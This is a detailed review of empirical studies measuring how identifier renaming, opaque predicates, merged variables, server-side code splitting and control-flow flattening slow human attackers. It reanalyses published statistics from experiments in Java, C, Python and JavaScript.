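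Renaming identifiers reduced success in change tasks. The researchers express the effect as an odds ratio, where odds are the number of successes per failure. On clear code, 15 successes and 3 failures give odds of 5, while 8 successes and 12 failures on renamed code give odds of about 0.67. The published ratio of clear-code odds to renamed-code odds is about 7 in experiment I and about 4 in experiment II.

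In experiment I, the success rate fell by roughly half, from 83% on clear code to 40% on obfuscated code. In experiment II, it fell from 87% to 60%. An odds ratio of seven compares odds, not success rates, so it doesn't mean that seven times as many students succeeded on clear code.

The 2008 paper by Ceccato and colleagues also gives an odds ratio of 7.1 for change tasks, but this isn't separate evidence, because its counts of right and wrong answers match those of experiment I exactly. The paper describes a first experiment with eight students, who could not have produced the 18 and 20 results in its table with two change tasks each. Those numbers fit the ten students of the later papers, one of whom missed the second session.

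Renaming made students less accurate at changing programs but not at answering questions about them, perhaps because a student can find the right line without understanding what else depends on it, whereas a modified program has to work. The students also did the change tasks last, after renaming had already slowed them down, so they may have run out of time. That may have happened in experiment I, where they didn't clearly agree that they had had enough time. It is a poor explanation for Turin, where the students strongly agreed that they had, and where a correct change to renamed code took ten minutes on average.

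Opaque predicates had no significant effect on success in either kind of task. The students at Sannio did slightly better with them than with clear code.

The direct comparisons in experiments IV and V also showed no significant difference in success, but they were weak tests. In experiment V, the bachelor's students in London completed only two of 38 changes, so the tasks were too hard to show which obfuscation hindered them more. In experiment IV, the success rate was 75% with both obfuscations, but the published counts cover only 20 of the 50 change tasks (two each for 12 students with renamed code and 13 with opaque predicates). If the missing tasks were failures, the rates would be 25% with renaming and 35% with opaque predicates.

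### How long the correct answers took

The times below are means in minutes for correct answers only, so they leave out everyone whom the obfuscation defeated.

| Experiment | Comprehension task | Change task |
|---|---|---|
| I | clear 7.4, renamed 19.0 | clear 11.4, renamed 14.8 |
| II | clear 4.8, renamed 12.5 | clear 4.5, renamed 9.9 |
| III | clear 4.2, opaque 5.2 | clear 5.6, opaque 8.6 |
| IV | renamed 19.3, opaque 17.8 | renamed 11.5, opaque 11.3 |
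| V | renamed 32.9, opaque 17.9 | none correct on renamed code |

In both experiments that compared renamed code with clear code, students took about 2.6 times as long to complete comprehension tasks correctly when the identifiers were renamed. For change tasks, the students in Turin took 2.2 times as long, while the increase of about 30% in experiment I wasn't significant. Renaming caused more failures in the change tasks but not in the comprehension tasks.

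Opaque predicates added about 24% to the time for comprehension, which wasn't significant, and 54% to the time for changes, which was.

From these experiments, Ceccato and colleagues conclude that comprehension takes about twice as long with renaming as with opaque predicates. That figure comes from the London students. In experiment IV the times were 19.3 and 17.8 minutes, a difference that chance could easily produce. A safer conclusion is that renaming has a clear effect compared with unobfuscated code, that opaque predicates have a smaller one, and that the two direct comparisons only partly confirm this ranking.

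The groups of students differed too much for comparisons between experiments to settle the matter. Master's students needed 5.2 minutes for a comprehension task with opaque predicates at Sannio and 17.8 minutes at Trento, with the same tasks, programs and obfuscation. That gap is larger than any effect of obfuscation on average times in the family of experiments. A figure such as "13 minutes for a comprehension task on renamed code" is therefore of little use as a human baseline without a description of the participants.

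The researchers also calculated efficiency, the number of correct tasks per minute. For comprehension it fell from 0.08 to 0.02 in experiment I when the code was renamed, and from 0.15 to 0.06 in experiment II. For changes in Turin it fell from 0.24 to 0.07. With opaque predicates it fell only from 0.19 to 0.16 for comprehension and from 0.18 to 0.13 for changes, and neither drop was significant. (The published effect sizes for change tasks repeat those for comprehension digit for digit, which looks like a copying error, so the means are the better guide.)

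Ceccato and colleagues wrote in 2009, based on similar efficiency figures, that an attacker would need two to four times as long when identifiers are renamed. But efficiency also falls when more people fail. Those who succeeded took 1.3 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the experiment and the task.

### Why the simpler technique did better

Opaque predicates are much more sophisticated than identifier renaming, especially the pointer-based kind used in these experiments, which relies on a structure of linked objects that keeps changing while the program runs.

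The tasks, however, depended heavily on finding the right place in the code. These invented lines show how each technique might treat the statement that uses up fuel:

```
fuel = fuel - burn;                                      // clear
x7 = x7 - q2;                                            // renamed
if (p == r) fuel = fuel - burn; else fuel = laps + 3;    // opaque predicate
```

An attacker who wants endless fuel can search the clear code for "fuel". The search works just as well on the version with the opaque predicate, and the attacker doesn't need to find out whether `p` equals `r`, because they can disable both branches. In the renamed version the search finds nothing, so the attacker has to work back from something the obfuscator couldn't rename, such as the library call that draws the fuel level on the screen.

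Students' answers to the questionnaires afterwards fit this explanation. In experiment I, they reported that renaming made the relevant code harder to find, but not harder to understand or change. The Turin students found all three tasks harder. The Sannio students reported no more difficulty with opaque predicates than with clear code on any of these tasks. This is what one would expect from Votipka's interviews, in which experts jumped between recognisable clues and seldom tried to understand the whole program.

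Running the program also helps against opaque predicates. A condition may be hard to work out by reading the code, but a debugger shows its value when the program reaches it. An attacker can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program, in each branch and then play the game for a while. The breakpoints in the fake branches never trigger, so the attacker can delete that code. Running the program doesn't recover the original names, but the attacker can watch what a piece of code does and guess its purpose.

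Ceccato and colleagues offer this as a reason for the weak effect of opaque predicates, but they have little direct evidence that students used the trick. Although the students at Sannio agreed that running the program helped them understand obfuscated code, they didn't report significantly more runs or debugging sessions with opaque predicates than with clear code. They may have needed only one or two runs, or they may have ignored the extra branches.

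Renaming identifiers made people run the program more. In experiment I, students typically ran the renamed program four to ten times and the clear one two to four times. They ran it without the debugger, which they found difficult to use. The PhD students in Turin used the debugger instead, running it two to four times on renamed code and once on clear code. They also used Eclipse's renaming command more, so once they had worked out what `x7` meant, they could change it to `fuel` throughout. Less experienced students tended to leave the meaningless names in place.

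These results reverse the ranking that a simple complexity metric would give. If E in the potency formula is the number of lines, opaque predicates score 3,783/1,215 − 1 = 2.1 for the game and 3,642/1,030 − 1 = 2.5 for the chat client. Renaming again scores zero, but it more than doubled comprehension time.

The experiments tested only opaque predicates that a decompiler can handle. The available tools insert predicates directly into bytecode, which makes decompilers fail, so the researchers wrote their own tool to insert them into source code and give the students something to read. The experiments therefore measured how much the fake branches confuse a reader. They did not measure the time an attacker would need to repair the decompiler's input or read bytecode, which could be long. The strength of opaque predicates also depends on how complicated the conditions are and how plausible the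 fake code looks, whereas one meaningless name works about as well as another.

None of the five experiments combined renaming with opaque predicates. Renaming would remove the names that helped students get past the opaque predicates, so the two together might cause more delay than the separate results suggest.

### The fastest attackers

The researchers also compared the shortest time anyone took to solve each task, because a defender may care more about the quickest attacker than the average one. The first person to break a protection can publish a small program that lets everyone else break it.

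Ceccato and colleagues report that renaming identifiers made tasks take ten to 25 times as long in the worst case. In experiment I, the fastest time for finding the number that marks a public chat message was one minute in clear code and 25 minutes in renamed code. In Turin, the fastest change that let a car cut through the middle of the track took one minute in clear code and ten in renamed code.

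That summary rests on the most extreme cases. The 2009 paper lists 16 comparisons, covering eight tasks in each of two experiments. In ten, the fastest student with clear code beat the fastest with renamed code, or nobody solved the renamed version. In two the times were equal, and in the other four the fastest student had renamed code. One student in Turin took less than a minute to make the fuel in the renamed game inexhaustible. Each fastest time also comes from a small group, about five people for each version of a program in experiment I, so one unusually quick or lucky student could change it completely. The data don't support the claim that renaming will make the best attacker take ten times as long.

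The only difference that the researchers considered large enough to matter for opaque predicates favored the attacker. At Sannio, no student with the unobfuscated chat client managed to give every message the same time stamp, while the fastest student with opaque predicates did it in five minutes.

### Whether experience helps

More experienced students did better overall. When experience was measured by degree level, its effect on efficiency was significant for change tasks and borderline for comprehension tasks.

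In 2009 Ceccato and colleagues concluded that obfuscation narrows the gap between skilled and less skilled attackers, but the narrowing was not statistically significant in either of their two comparisons. It was still not significant when the researchers analysed all five experiments. In change tasks, the difference in efficiency between PhD and master's students was 0.66 standard deviations on clear code and 0.26 on renamed code. In comprehension tasks, the gap between students with high and low exam grades also narrowed.

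The design was not well suited to comparing degree levels. All the PhD students came from one university and all the bachelor's students from another, so a difference between degree levels could just as well be a difference between universities. In addition, none of the PhD students saw opaque predicates, and none of the bachelor's students saw clear code.

In comprehension tasks, students were more efficient in the second session than in the first, but nearly all of the improvement was on unobfuscated code. This suggests that what they learned from the first program helped little when the second was obfuscated.

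### Replications on the same programs

Ceccato's group put its programs and instructions online, and other researchers used them. In *An(other) Exercise in Measuring the Strength of Source Code Obfuscation*, Zhuang, Protsenko and colleagues (2014) tested opaque predicates, name overloading, and both together. Name overloading is a harsher kind of renaming that gives many things the same name wherever Java can still tell them apart. For example, two methods can both be called `a` if one takes a number and the other takes text.

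```
void refuel(int n) {...}    void greet(String s) {...}    // before
void a(int n) {...}         void a(String s) {...}        // after
```

Performance fell as the level of obfuscation rose, but only name overloading had a statistically significant effect. This only weakly supports the earlier ranking, because Zhang and colleagues report just 12 participants and a one-hour session. With so few people, opaque predicates could have had a considerable effect that did not reach significance.

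The larger follow-up, *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues, 2018), partially repeated the experiments with 66 university students and again tested two obfuscation methods. It reused the published materials but with a slightly different set of obfuscations, according to *Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025).

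The replication was also shorter, at an hour and a half instead of two sessions of two hours, and all four tasks consisted of locating something in the code. It had no change tasks, so it couldn't check the finding that renaming makes attackers fail more often when they modify a program. The researchers assigned students to four groups at random, without first balancing the groups by skill. As Zhang and colleagues point out, some of the differences between groups could then come from who happened to be in them. About a quarter of the students had taken a course on obfuscation, which could make an uneven split matter more.

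Hänsch and colleagues confirmed that both obfuscation methods made the programs harder to understand. They also logged which Eclipse features the students used, whereas Ceccato's group had relied on questionnaires. From these logs they concluded that some obfuscations significantly hinder people even when a tool for reversing them is available. They present this as the first empirical support for Collberg's distinction between potency and resilience, since such obfuscations are potent against people but not resilient against tools. The opaque predicates in Ceccato's experiments seem to be the opposite case, because their conditions are hard for static analysis tools but hindered the students little.

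Their main result was that experienced programmers generally understood the programs better than inexperienced ones, but the gap was considerably smaller on obfuscated code. Ceccato's group had suspected this pattern in 2009 but could not establish it. The smaller gap also means that obfuscation reduced the experienced students' performance more than that of the inexperienced students.

A likely reason is that much of a programmer's experience is knowing what to expect from other programmers' code. Someone who has read a lot of Java can usually guess from a name like `updateUserList` what a method does, where it is and what calls it. Obfuscation removes the names or breaks up the familiar structure, so these guesses stop working and even experienced programmers have to trace the code step by step, though they may do it somewhat faster. The students in Ceccato's second session did not improve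 on obfuscated code, which fits this explanation, but neither experiment tested it directly.

Experience in reverse engineering may still help. In the *RE-Mind* sessions, frequent reverse engineers were several times faster than people who had never done it, on programs that had no function names but weren't obfuscated. Presumably they were used to working without names. Years of programming are therefore a poor basis for matching groups in an experiment on obfuscated code, including one that gives only one group AI assistance. It would probably be better to match them on practice with reverse engineering and with the particular obfuscation.

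## Experiments on C programs: merged variables, split code and layered flattening

After the Java experiments on renamed identifiers and fake branches, three experiments at the Politecnico di Torino tested other protections on C programs. The participants were nearly all master's students who knew C but had taken no course in reverse engineering. They worked on source code, as if a decompiler had already recovered it perfectly, so their times exclude the work of turning a binary into readable code.

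### Merged variables and the sixfold delay

Viticchié and colleagues used 15 students to test an obfuscation that merges several variables into one. Each student attacked one clear program and a different program with merged variables, and had an hour and three quarters for each.

The easier program, Lotto, compares the player's seven numbers with a winning sequence written into the code, and the students had to find that sequence. In clear code they could look for a list of small numbers. Merging can turn two of them, say 7 and 12, into the single constant 51539607559, which is 12 × 2³² + 7. A reader has to notice that the constant holds two numbers and work out where one ends and the other begins.

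The other program, Lottery, receives a random value from a server and derives seven numbers between 1 and 39 from it. The students had to make it draw only numbers up to 20, in a way that the server would accept, without seeing the server's code.

| Program and version | Successes | Mean time, all attempts | Attacks per hour, successful students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto, clear | 6 of 6 | 6.5 minutes | 10.75 |
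| Lotto, merged | 5 of 7 | 56.4 minutes | 1.61 |
| Lottery, clear | 3 of 7 | 30.0 minutes | 3.98 |
| Lottery, merged | 1 of 7 | 94.6 minutes | 0.65 |

Regano and colleagues later summarised this study as showing that merged variables delay attacks by a factor of six. That figure comes from the last column of the table. Viticchié and colleagues converted each successful student's time into attacks per hour, so a student who took 30 minutes scored 2. They then divided the average score for clear code by the average for merged code, which gave 6.6 for Lotto and 6.1 for Lottery.

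An average of rates can differ a lot from an average of times. If one student takes 10 minutes and another takes 90, their rates are 6 and 0.67 per hour. The average rate is 3.3 per hour, which corresponds to 18 minutes, but the average time is 50 minutes. Viticchié and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that gives more weight to quick attackers, so one fast student can change the result considerably. On the merged version of Lotto, the standard deviation of the rates (1.9) was larger than their average.

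The sixfold figure is also based on only 15 successes, nine on clear code and six on merged code. The comparison for Lottery is between three people and one.

Average times rose 8.7-fold for Lotto and 3.2-fold for Lottery, but these averages are hard to interpret because they include failed attempts. On the merged version of Lottery, six of the seven students failed and the average time was 95 of the 105 minutes allowed, so the time limit probably cut off many attempts. On the clear version, four students failed, and they must have stopped long before the limit because the average was only 30 minutes.

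Merging variables slowed the students down, and the effect was highly statistically significant, but there is too little data to tell whether attacks took three, six or nine times as long. Success fell from nine of 13 attempts to six of 14. This drop was not statistically significant, which Viticchié and colleagues attribute mainly to the small sample.

Students also used the debugger more on merged code, and more of them spent most of their time running the program. This makes sense because the program must separate the merged values before using them, and a debugger can show the separate values at that point.

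### Moving code to a server

*Empirical Assessment of the Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (Viticchié, Regano and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 87 master's students attacked SpaceGame, a 1,873-line open-source program in which the player steers a spaceship around a text screen. The students had two hours to make every key press move the ship two characters instead of one. Assistants checked each attack with sequences of key presses that the students had not seen.

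Each student received one of three versions. One was the clear program. In another, the researchers had moved a single block of 28 statements, which calculates an object's new position, to a server. In the third, they had moved the calculations for the eight directions separately, in pieces of one or two statements. In condensed form, the code for moving north looks like this:

```
case N: row--; break;                    // clear
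row = ask_value_from_server(1, 1);       // one large piece: the cases are gone
case N: synch_with_server(1); break;     // small pieces: the cases remain
```

In the clear version, a student can change each step from one to two, or call the movement function twice. The protected versions don't contain the arithmetic. The student can still alter a value before sending it to the server or after receiving it, for example by adding one to a coordinate that the server has just increased, but must first work out what the server does with the values. The student can also still call the function twice, but doing so without crashing the game is much harder.

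The success rate fell from 89% on clear code to 52% with small pieces, which protected the program better than the single large piece.

The small pieces were harder to attack, even though they leave the list of directions on the user's machine, where an attacker can use it to work out what the missing code is for. This is probably because the program then contains 17 calls that exchange messages with the server, compared with five for the large piece, and an attacker who changes the code has to keep all these exchanges synchronized. However, the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of messages from that of the size of the pieces.

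The students could attack the function with the missing code, the functions that call it, or both. Viticchié and colleagues found that success rates differed between these strategies, and that successful students approached the attack differently from those who failed.

One group worked on unprotected code, so this experiment allows a direct estimate of the protection's effect, but only for one program and one task. The evidence on delay is less prominent than the evidence on success, as the abstract gives no figure for time. Regano and colleagues later describe the study as also finding longer attack times, but they don't say how much longer.

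### Planted bugs in flattened code

Neither of these experiments tested a combination of protections. Regano and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to measure how layering several obfuscations on the same code affects people. They published a preprint in November 2025 and the journal version in 2026. They recruited 152 master's students from a computer security course and gave those who participated diligently two extra points out of 30 on the exam, whether or not their attacks succeeded. Of the students, 78% had at least a year's experience with C, and 89% had less than three months' experience of reverse engineering. The students used their own laptops and tools but had no access to AI.

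The students worked on three small programs: an arithmetic quiz, a program that writes numbers as words, and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers planted a bug in each, and the students had to find and remove it. These are the faulty lines, without obfuscation:

```
if (atoi(p) == (result & 0xF0CACC1A))    // quiz
printf("%s", name1[*p - '/']);           // numbers as words
return matrix[i][0] = 'O';               // tic-tac-toe
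```

In the quiz, `result` holds the correct answer, and the `&` operation sets some of its binary digits to 0. If the correct answer is 7, the program accepts only 2. In the second program, the character `/` should be `0`. Since `/` comes just before `0` in the character table, every digit comes out one too high, and 2 becomes "three". In the third program, the line should report who has won, but it first replaces the winner's mark with the computer's, so the computer wins even when the player has three in a row.

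All three bugs show up as soon as someone runs the program, and the correction is trivial. The hard part is finding the right place, so the task mainly measures how quickly people can find their way through the code. Sometimes it required very little understanding. One student noticed an odd number in the quiz, wrote "I couldn't understand why there was an & 4039822362U", removed it and found that the program worked. (This is the number from the first line above, in decimal form.)

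Regano and colleagues used Tigress to flatten the programs in two ways. The first way splits the blocks of code into smaller ones before routing them through the dispatcher, so there are more cases to follow. The second uses opaque predicates to hide which block comes next. An invented example shows the difference:

```
next = 3;                                      // ordinary flattening
next = (x*x*(x+1)*(x+1) % 4 == 0) ? 3 : 8;     // with an opaque predicate
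```

The condition is always true, so block 3 always comes next. The layered version combines both, so it has more blocks and hides the order in which they run.

All the obfuscated versions also replaced text strings with calls to a function that produces the text when the program runs. Students therefore couldn't search the quiz for "Wrong!" and find the faulty comparison just above it, as most of the experts in Votipka's interviews would probably have tried to do. So even the versions with a "single" technique had two kinds of protection.

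Each student first had 40 minutes to fix one of the programs without obfuscation, as a warm-up. They then had 70 minutes for each of the other two programs, one with a single flattening technique and one with both. Some students worked on the layered version first and others worked on it second. The researchers counted a task as successful if the corrected program compiled and passed all their tests.

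### Layering reduced success

The published percentages correspond to the following counts. The table combines the two single techniques, because the difference between them was not significant.

| Program | Success with one technique | Success with both |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic quiz | 35 of 50 (70%) | 17 of 52 (33%) |
| Numbers as words | 37 of 51 (73%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 40 of 51 (78%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
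| All three | 112 of 152 (74%) | 74 of 152 (49%) |

Regano and colleagues estimate that layering cut the odds of success by a factor of 5.4 compared with flattening with split blocks, the weaker single technique in their analysis. The factor was just under three compared with flattening with opaque predicates.

The success rate fell by about a third, from 74% to 49%. The discussion in the journal version describes this as a three- to sixfold reduction in the success rate, but those factors apply to the odds. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about three, which is smaller than the published fivefold figure. The published figures come from a statistical model that allows for the program, task order and differences between students. Models that allow for individual differences normally produce larger odds ratios than pooled counts do, so the fivefold figure isn't directly comparable with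 ratios calculated from raw percentages.

Regano and colleagues contradict themselves about which program was hardest. In their text, the odds of success on the arithmetic quiz are twice those on the other two programs, but their table of model results shows the opposite. The journal version has the same contradiction. The table isn't enough to resolve it, because the estimate for layering is missing its minus sign. However, students fixed the quiz in 51% of attempts, compared with 67% for the number program and 65% for tic-tac-toe, so the quiz was the hardest and the text is wrong.

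Nearly all of that difference came from the layered versions. The success rates for the three programs were within eight percentage points of each other when a single technique was used. With both techniques, the success rate for the quiz fell to 33%, while the rates for the others stayed above 50%. Layering also made the quiz much longer than the other two programs.

Tic-tac-toe was hardest when measured by time. Students who fixed it took about 11 minutes longer than those who fixed the quiz. Regano and colleagues suspect that something in the game's logic made it difficult. Another possibility is that it required more editing, since the faulty assignment appears in four places, for rows, columns and the two diagonals, while each of the other bugs requires a single change.

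### Why successful students were hardly slower

Layering added only about six minutes to successful attempts, or 14% of the 41-minute reference time. Compared with flattening with opaque predicates, it added about two minutes, or 5%. Practice had a larger effect. Students were about seven and a half minutes faster on their second obfuscated program than on their first, and some remarked that the two programs' code looked similar.

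The six-minute estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 12 minutes, and the published p-value is 0.050, at the usual significance threshold. This may explain another contradiction in the paper. The results section calls the delay statistically significant, but the conclusion says there was no significant link with time.

Regano and colleagues conclude that more complex code mostly reduces the number of people who succeed and has little effect on how long they take. But the 70-minute limit could produce the same pattern even if layering slowed everyone down a lot. Suppose five people need 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes with a single technique. All finish in time, with an average of 40 minutes. If layering doubles everyone's time, they need 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 minutes. Only the first two finish, so the average for successful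 attempts rises by only 25%, to 50 minutes.

Something like this probably happened in the experiment. Most failed attempts lasted until the end of the session, and students considered the time sufficient in only 57% of tasks. Regano and colleagues suggest in an appendix that some students who failed might have succeeded with more time. They recorded times for failed attempts but left them out of the analysis. A survival analysis could use those times by treating an unfinished attempt as one that takes longer than 70 minutes. The researchers have published their data, so others could do this.

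The appendix also examines how the students worked. They described their steps after each task, including the warm-up, and 373 of the 456 reports were coherent enough to analyse. Some students started from the program's output and traced it back to the bug, while others started at the main function and followed the program forward, often with a debugger. As in the *RE-Mind* sessions, neither approach proved better. The protections did not noticeably change how students approached the task. This is consistent with obfuscation making the same work slower, so that more students ran out of time.

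The experiment cannot show how much flattening slows people compared with clear code. Students saw clear code only in the warm-up, which always came first, lasted 40 minutes instead of 70, and included most of the problems with setting up laptops. Regano and colleagues therefore left the warm-up out of their statistical tests. The preprint lists a comparison of clear and obfuscated versions among the study's strengths, but the journal version omits this claim. The researchers offer their results as a human baseline for the extra effort that obfuscation causes, against which others could test attackers who use AI. However, this baseline covers only the extra effort of adding a second flattening technique to the first.

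### Whether code metrics predict human difficulty

The potency formula compares a complexity metric before and after obfuscation. Ceccato, in *On the Need for More Human Studies to Assess Software Protection*, argued that researchers have to check such metrics in studies with people. Regano and colleagues tested whether program length, one such metric, predicted how well students performed.

Longer programs had lower success rates. In the study's model, every extra hundred lines reduced the odds of success by about 27%. This corresponds to a 24-fold reduction per thousand lines, but that figure is a large extrapolation because the obfuscated programs ranged from 255 to 1,024 lines.

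The researchers then compared two models that predicted whether an attempt would succeed, one from the number of lines and the other from the program and the obfuscation technique. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The line-count model scored 0.894 and the other scored 0.897, a difference that chance could easily produce. Models based on the students' results in C tests scored only about 0.7.

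Regano and colleagues call this the first scientific evidence that such metrics correlate with people's success at understanding code. It supports Collberg's idea, but there are several reasons for caution.

In each of the three programs, the layered version was by far the longest, so line count largely indicates whether a program had one technique or two. The experiment therefore can't show whether students failed because there was more code or because the two techniques reinforced each other. It also can't show which metric matters, because the number of lines, the number of branches and cyclomatic complexity were almost perfectly correlated. The researchers used lines to represent all three.

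Small differences in length were a poorer guide to difficulty. The two versions of tic-tac-toe with a single technique had 255 and 259 lines, but one had a success rate of 69% and the other 88%. With about 25 students per version, this gap could be due to chance.

The AUC may also overstate how well both models predict. Both include a separate term for each student, so some of their accuracy may come from identifying the students who did well. Regano and colleagues describe no test on new students or new programs, and a defender would need one before relying on the number of lines to choose a protection.

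The number of lines had no significant relationship with how long successful students took, and the estimated effect was only a minute and a half per thousand lines. Tic-tac-toe was the shortest program in every version but took the longest. The 70-minute limit may hide part of a relationship here too, because the calculation leaves out students who needed more time on long programs.

Going from flattening with split blocks to layered flattening lengthened the arithmetic quiz from 426 to 1,024 lines, for which the formula gives a potency of 1,024/426 − 1 = 1.4. Across the three programs, the same step increased the time successful students took by 14%. Reading a potency of 1.4 as 140% more time for attackers would therefore overestimate that delay tenfold. The full delay, including students who ran out of time, was probably larger than 14%, but it can't be calculated from the formula.

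The other two Turin experiments did not set out to test metrics, but their published line counts allow the same calculation.

| Comparison | Lines | Potency by lines | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto, clear and merged variables | 238 and 291 | 0.22 | 6 of 6 and 5 of 7 |
| Lottery client, clear and merged variables | 62 and 84 | 0.35 | 3 of 7 and 1 of 7 |
| SpaceGame, clear and small pieces on a server | 1,873 and 1,880 | 0.004 | 89% and 52% |
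| Arithmetic quiz, split-block and layered flattening | 426 and 1,024 | 1.4 | 70% (both single techniques) and 33% |

Moving small pieces of SpaceGame to a server made the program only seven lines longer but reduced success by 37 percentage points, about as much as layering did for the quiz. The version with one large piece on the server was 23 lines shorter than the original, so its potency by line count is slightly negative. Potency based on cyclomatic complexity was also low, at 0.07 for the small pieces. The difficulty came from the missing code, which neither measure includes. Merging variables also hid information without adding much code. In that experiment, average time rose more for Lotto than for Lottery, although Lotto had the lower potency.

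Line count worked best in the experiment where every protection made the code longer by rearranging its control flow. Line count may therefore help a defender compare different strengths of the same kind of obfuscation. The results don't support using it to compare flattening with merged variables, code on a server or renamed identifiers.

In an earlier experiment, described in *An empirical examination of the reverse engineering process for binary files*, Sutherland, Kalb and colleagues (2006) had ten students with different levels of experience analyse and modify several compiled C programs. Ceccato reports that the students' ability correlated significantly with their success. Metrics calculated from the source code, however, were poor predictors of how long the attacks took.

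With ten participants, Sutherland and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and their result does not necessarily conflict with that of Regano's group. The students in Turin read the same source code that the researchers had measured, whereas participants in the earlier experiment worked from compiled programs, in which a short line of source code can become many machine instructions and the compiler may have rearranged or removed other lines. In the *RE-Mind* sessions, even the length of a block of disassembled code was only weakly related to how long people spent on it.

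A better test for binaries would calculate the metrics from the disassembly or decompiled code that the analyst reads. But Regano and colleagues point out that even the most advanced disassemblers may not recover enough of an obfuscated program to calculate the metrics.

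## A test in Python and JavaScript where more obfuscation was not always harder

In each of the Turin experiments, students succeeded less often on the more heavily protected code. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues published in March 2026, tested whether heavier protection always has this effect. They compared five versions of the same short functions in Python and JavaScript.

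The participants were 50 undergraduates in computer science. Sixteen had no experience with JavaScript, 14 had none with Python, and five had none with either. Each answered 12 questions, giving the exact output of a function for the input shown. They worked under supervision in one room and had 75 minutes, a pencil and paper. The researchers did not let them run the code, search the web, or use programming environments or AI.

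The functions came from HumanEval-X, a public collection of small programming problems. The researchers picked ten in each language, all with fewer than 15 lines and a cyclomatic complexity between 4 and 8. No participant saw the same function twice.

### Five versions of each function

One of the JavaScript functions computes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. In condensed form, two of its versions look like this:

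```
function myFunct(n) {                                    // original
  if (n == 0 || n == 1) return 0;
  if (n == 2) return 1;
  return myFunct(n-1) + myFunct(n-2) + myFunct(n-3); }

function smoothArea(_lastNSecs) {                        // misleading names
  if (_lastNSecs == 0 || _lastNSecs == 1) return 0;
  if (_lastNSecs == 2) return 1;
  return smoothArea(_lastNSecs-1) + smoothArea(_lastNSecs-2)
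       + smoothArea(_lastNSecs-3); }
```

Misleading renaming gives `n` a plausible name unrelated to the function, rather than a meaningless one. The researchers took these names from other people's programs and drew each function's names from one subject area so that they would seem to belong together.

The researchers replaced the function's name with the neutral `myFunct` in the original and every other version except the misleading one, because a descriptive name could have given the answer away.

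In another version, the researchers altered the control flow, but the two languages needed different tools. The JavaScript tool moved simple operations into separate functions, so that `n == 2` became a call such as `VuwWxy['mZikr'](n, 2)`. The Python tool flattened the code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, a follow-up with the same tools, give an example that looks roughly like this:

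```
while s < 3:
    if s == 0: f = [0, 0]; s += 1
    if s == 1: f = add_digits(num); s += 1
    if s == 2: return f[0] == f[1]
```

The blocks still appear in the order they run, so a reader can almost ignore the dispatcher. This makes the flattening much weaker than flattening that shuffles the blocks or hides the value of `s`. The fifth version of each function combined altered control flow with ordinary renaming.

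### Accuracy and time

| Version | JavaScript | Python | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 67 (43%) | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 40.5% |
| Renamed | 10 of 47 (21%) | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 38.7% |
| Misleading names | 16 of 61 (26%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 38.0% |
| Altered control flow | 16 of 62 (26%) | 26 of 61 (43%) | 34.1% |
| Renamed and altered | 10 of 63 (16%) | 27 of 56 (48%) | 31.1% |

In the combined column, accuracy falls at every step, as is usually assumed, but neither language shows that pattern on its own. In JavaScript, renaming alone halved accuracy, and also altering the control flow lowered it by only five more percentage points. Renaming similarly hindered students more than fake branches did in the Java experiments. In Python, participants did better on every obfuscated version than on the original code.

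Participants spent an average of 140 seconds on an original function and about a minute longer on an obfuscated one. The type of obfuscation made little difference to the time. At these averages, 12 questions take less than 40 minutes, so the time limit probably stopped few people, although some may have hurried towards the end.

Readers gave about 0.17 correct answers per minute on original code and 0.09 on code with both protections. Renamed Python looks less surprising by this measure. Python readers were more accurate on renamed code, but if they also needed an extra minute, their rate was about 0.16 on both the original and the renamed code. The published averages combine the two languages, so this is only a rough check.

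### How much of this could be chance

A two-proportion test divides the difference between two success rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The difference between renamed and original Python is 0.525 − 0.375 = 0.150. Dividing it by the standard error of 0.089 gives a z of about 1.7, which is not significant. The difference between original JavaScript and JavaScript with both protections is 0.433 − 0.159 = 0.274. Dividing it by the standard error of 0.076 gives a z of about 3.6, which chance would rarely produce. The drop from 40.5% to 31.1% across both languages gives a z of about 1.6, which is also not significant.

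The formula assumes that all the answers are independent, but each participant gave 12, and a good reader tends to get several right. All three z values therefore probably overstate the evidence. Each percentage in the table comes from only ten functions with about six answers each, so two or three unusual functions could produce the Python pattern. Renaming was also the largest of four possible improvements over the original Python, and picking out the largest makes a chance result more likely.

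So the experiment doesn't establish that renaming makes Python easier to read. It provides better evidence that renaming affected the two sets of questions differently. Renaming lowered accuracy by 22 points in JavaScript and raised it by 15 in Python, and the difference between those effects has a z of about 3.0.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python's strict layout helps readers follow the logic, while JavaScript readers depend more on names. But the study also used different functions and obfuscation tools for the two languages. When the JavaScript tool altered the control flow, it also rewrote ordinary numbers in hexadecimal (base 16). Some participants gave answers such as "0x1", so part of their difficulty was with the notation.

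Program complexity may also matter. For the functions with the highest cyclomatic complexity, accuracy in both languages was highest with renaming, lower with altered control flow, and lowest with the two combined. The results that departed from this order came from simpler functions. Altered control flow also reduced accuracy more in longer functions, whereas accuracy on renamed code rose with length, perhaps because longer code offers more clues to replace the names. Each subgroup contains only a few functions, but these patterns are a reason not to expect the Python result in a large commercial program.

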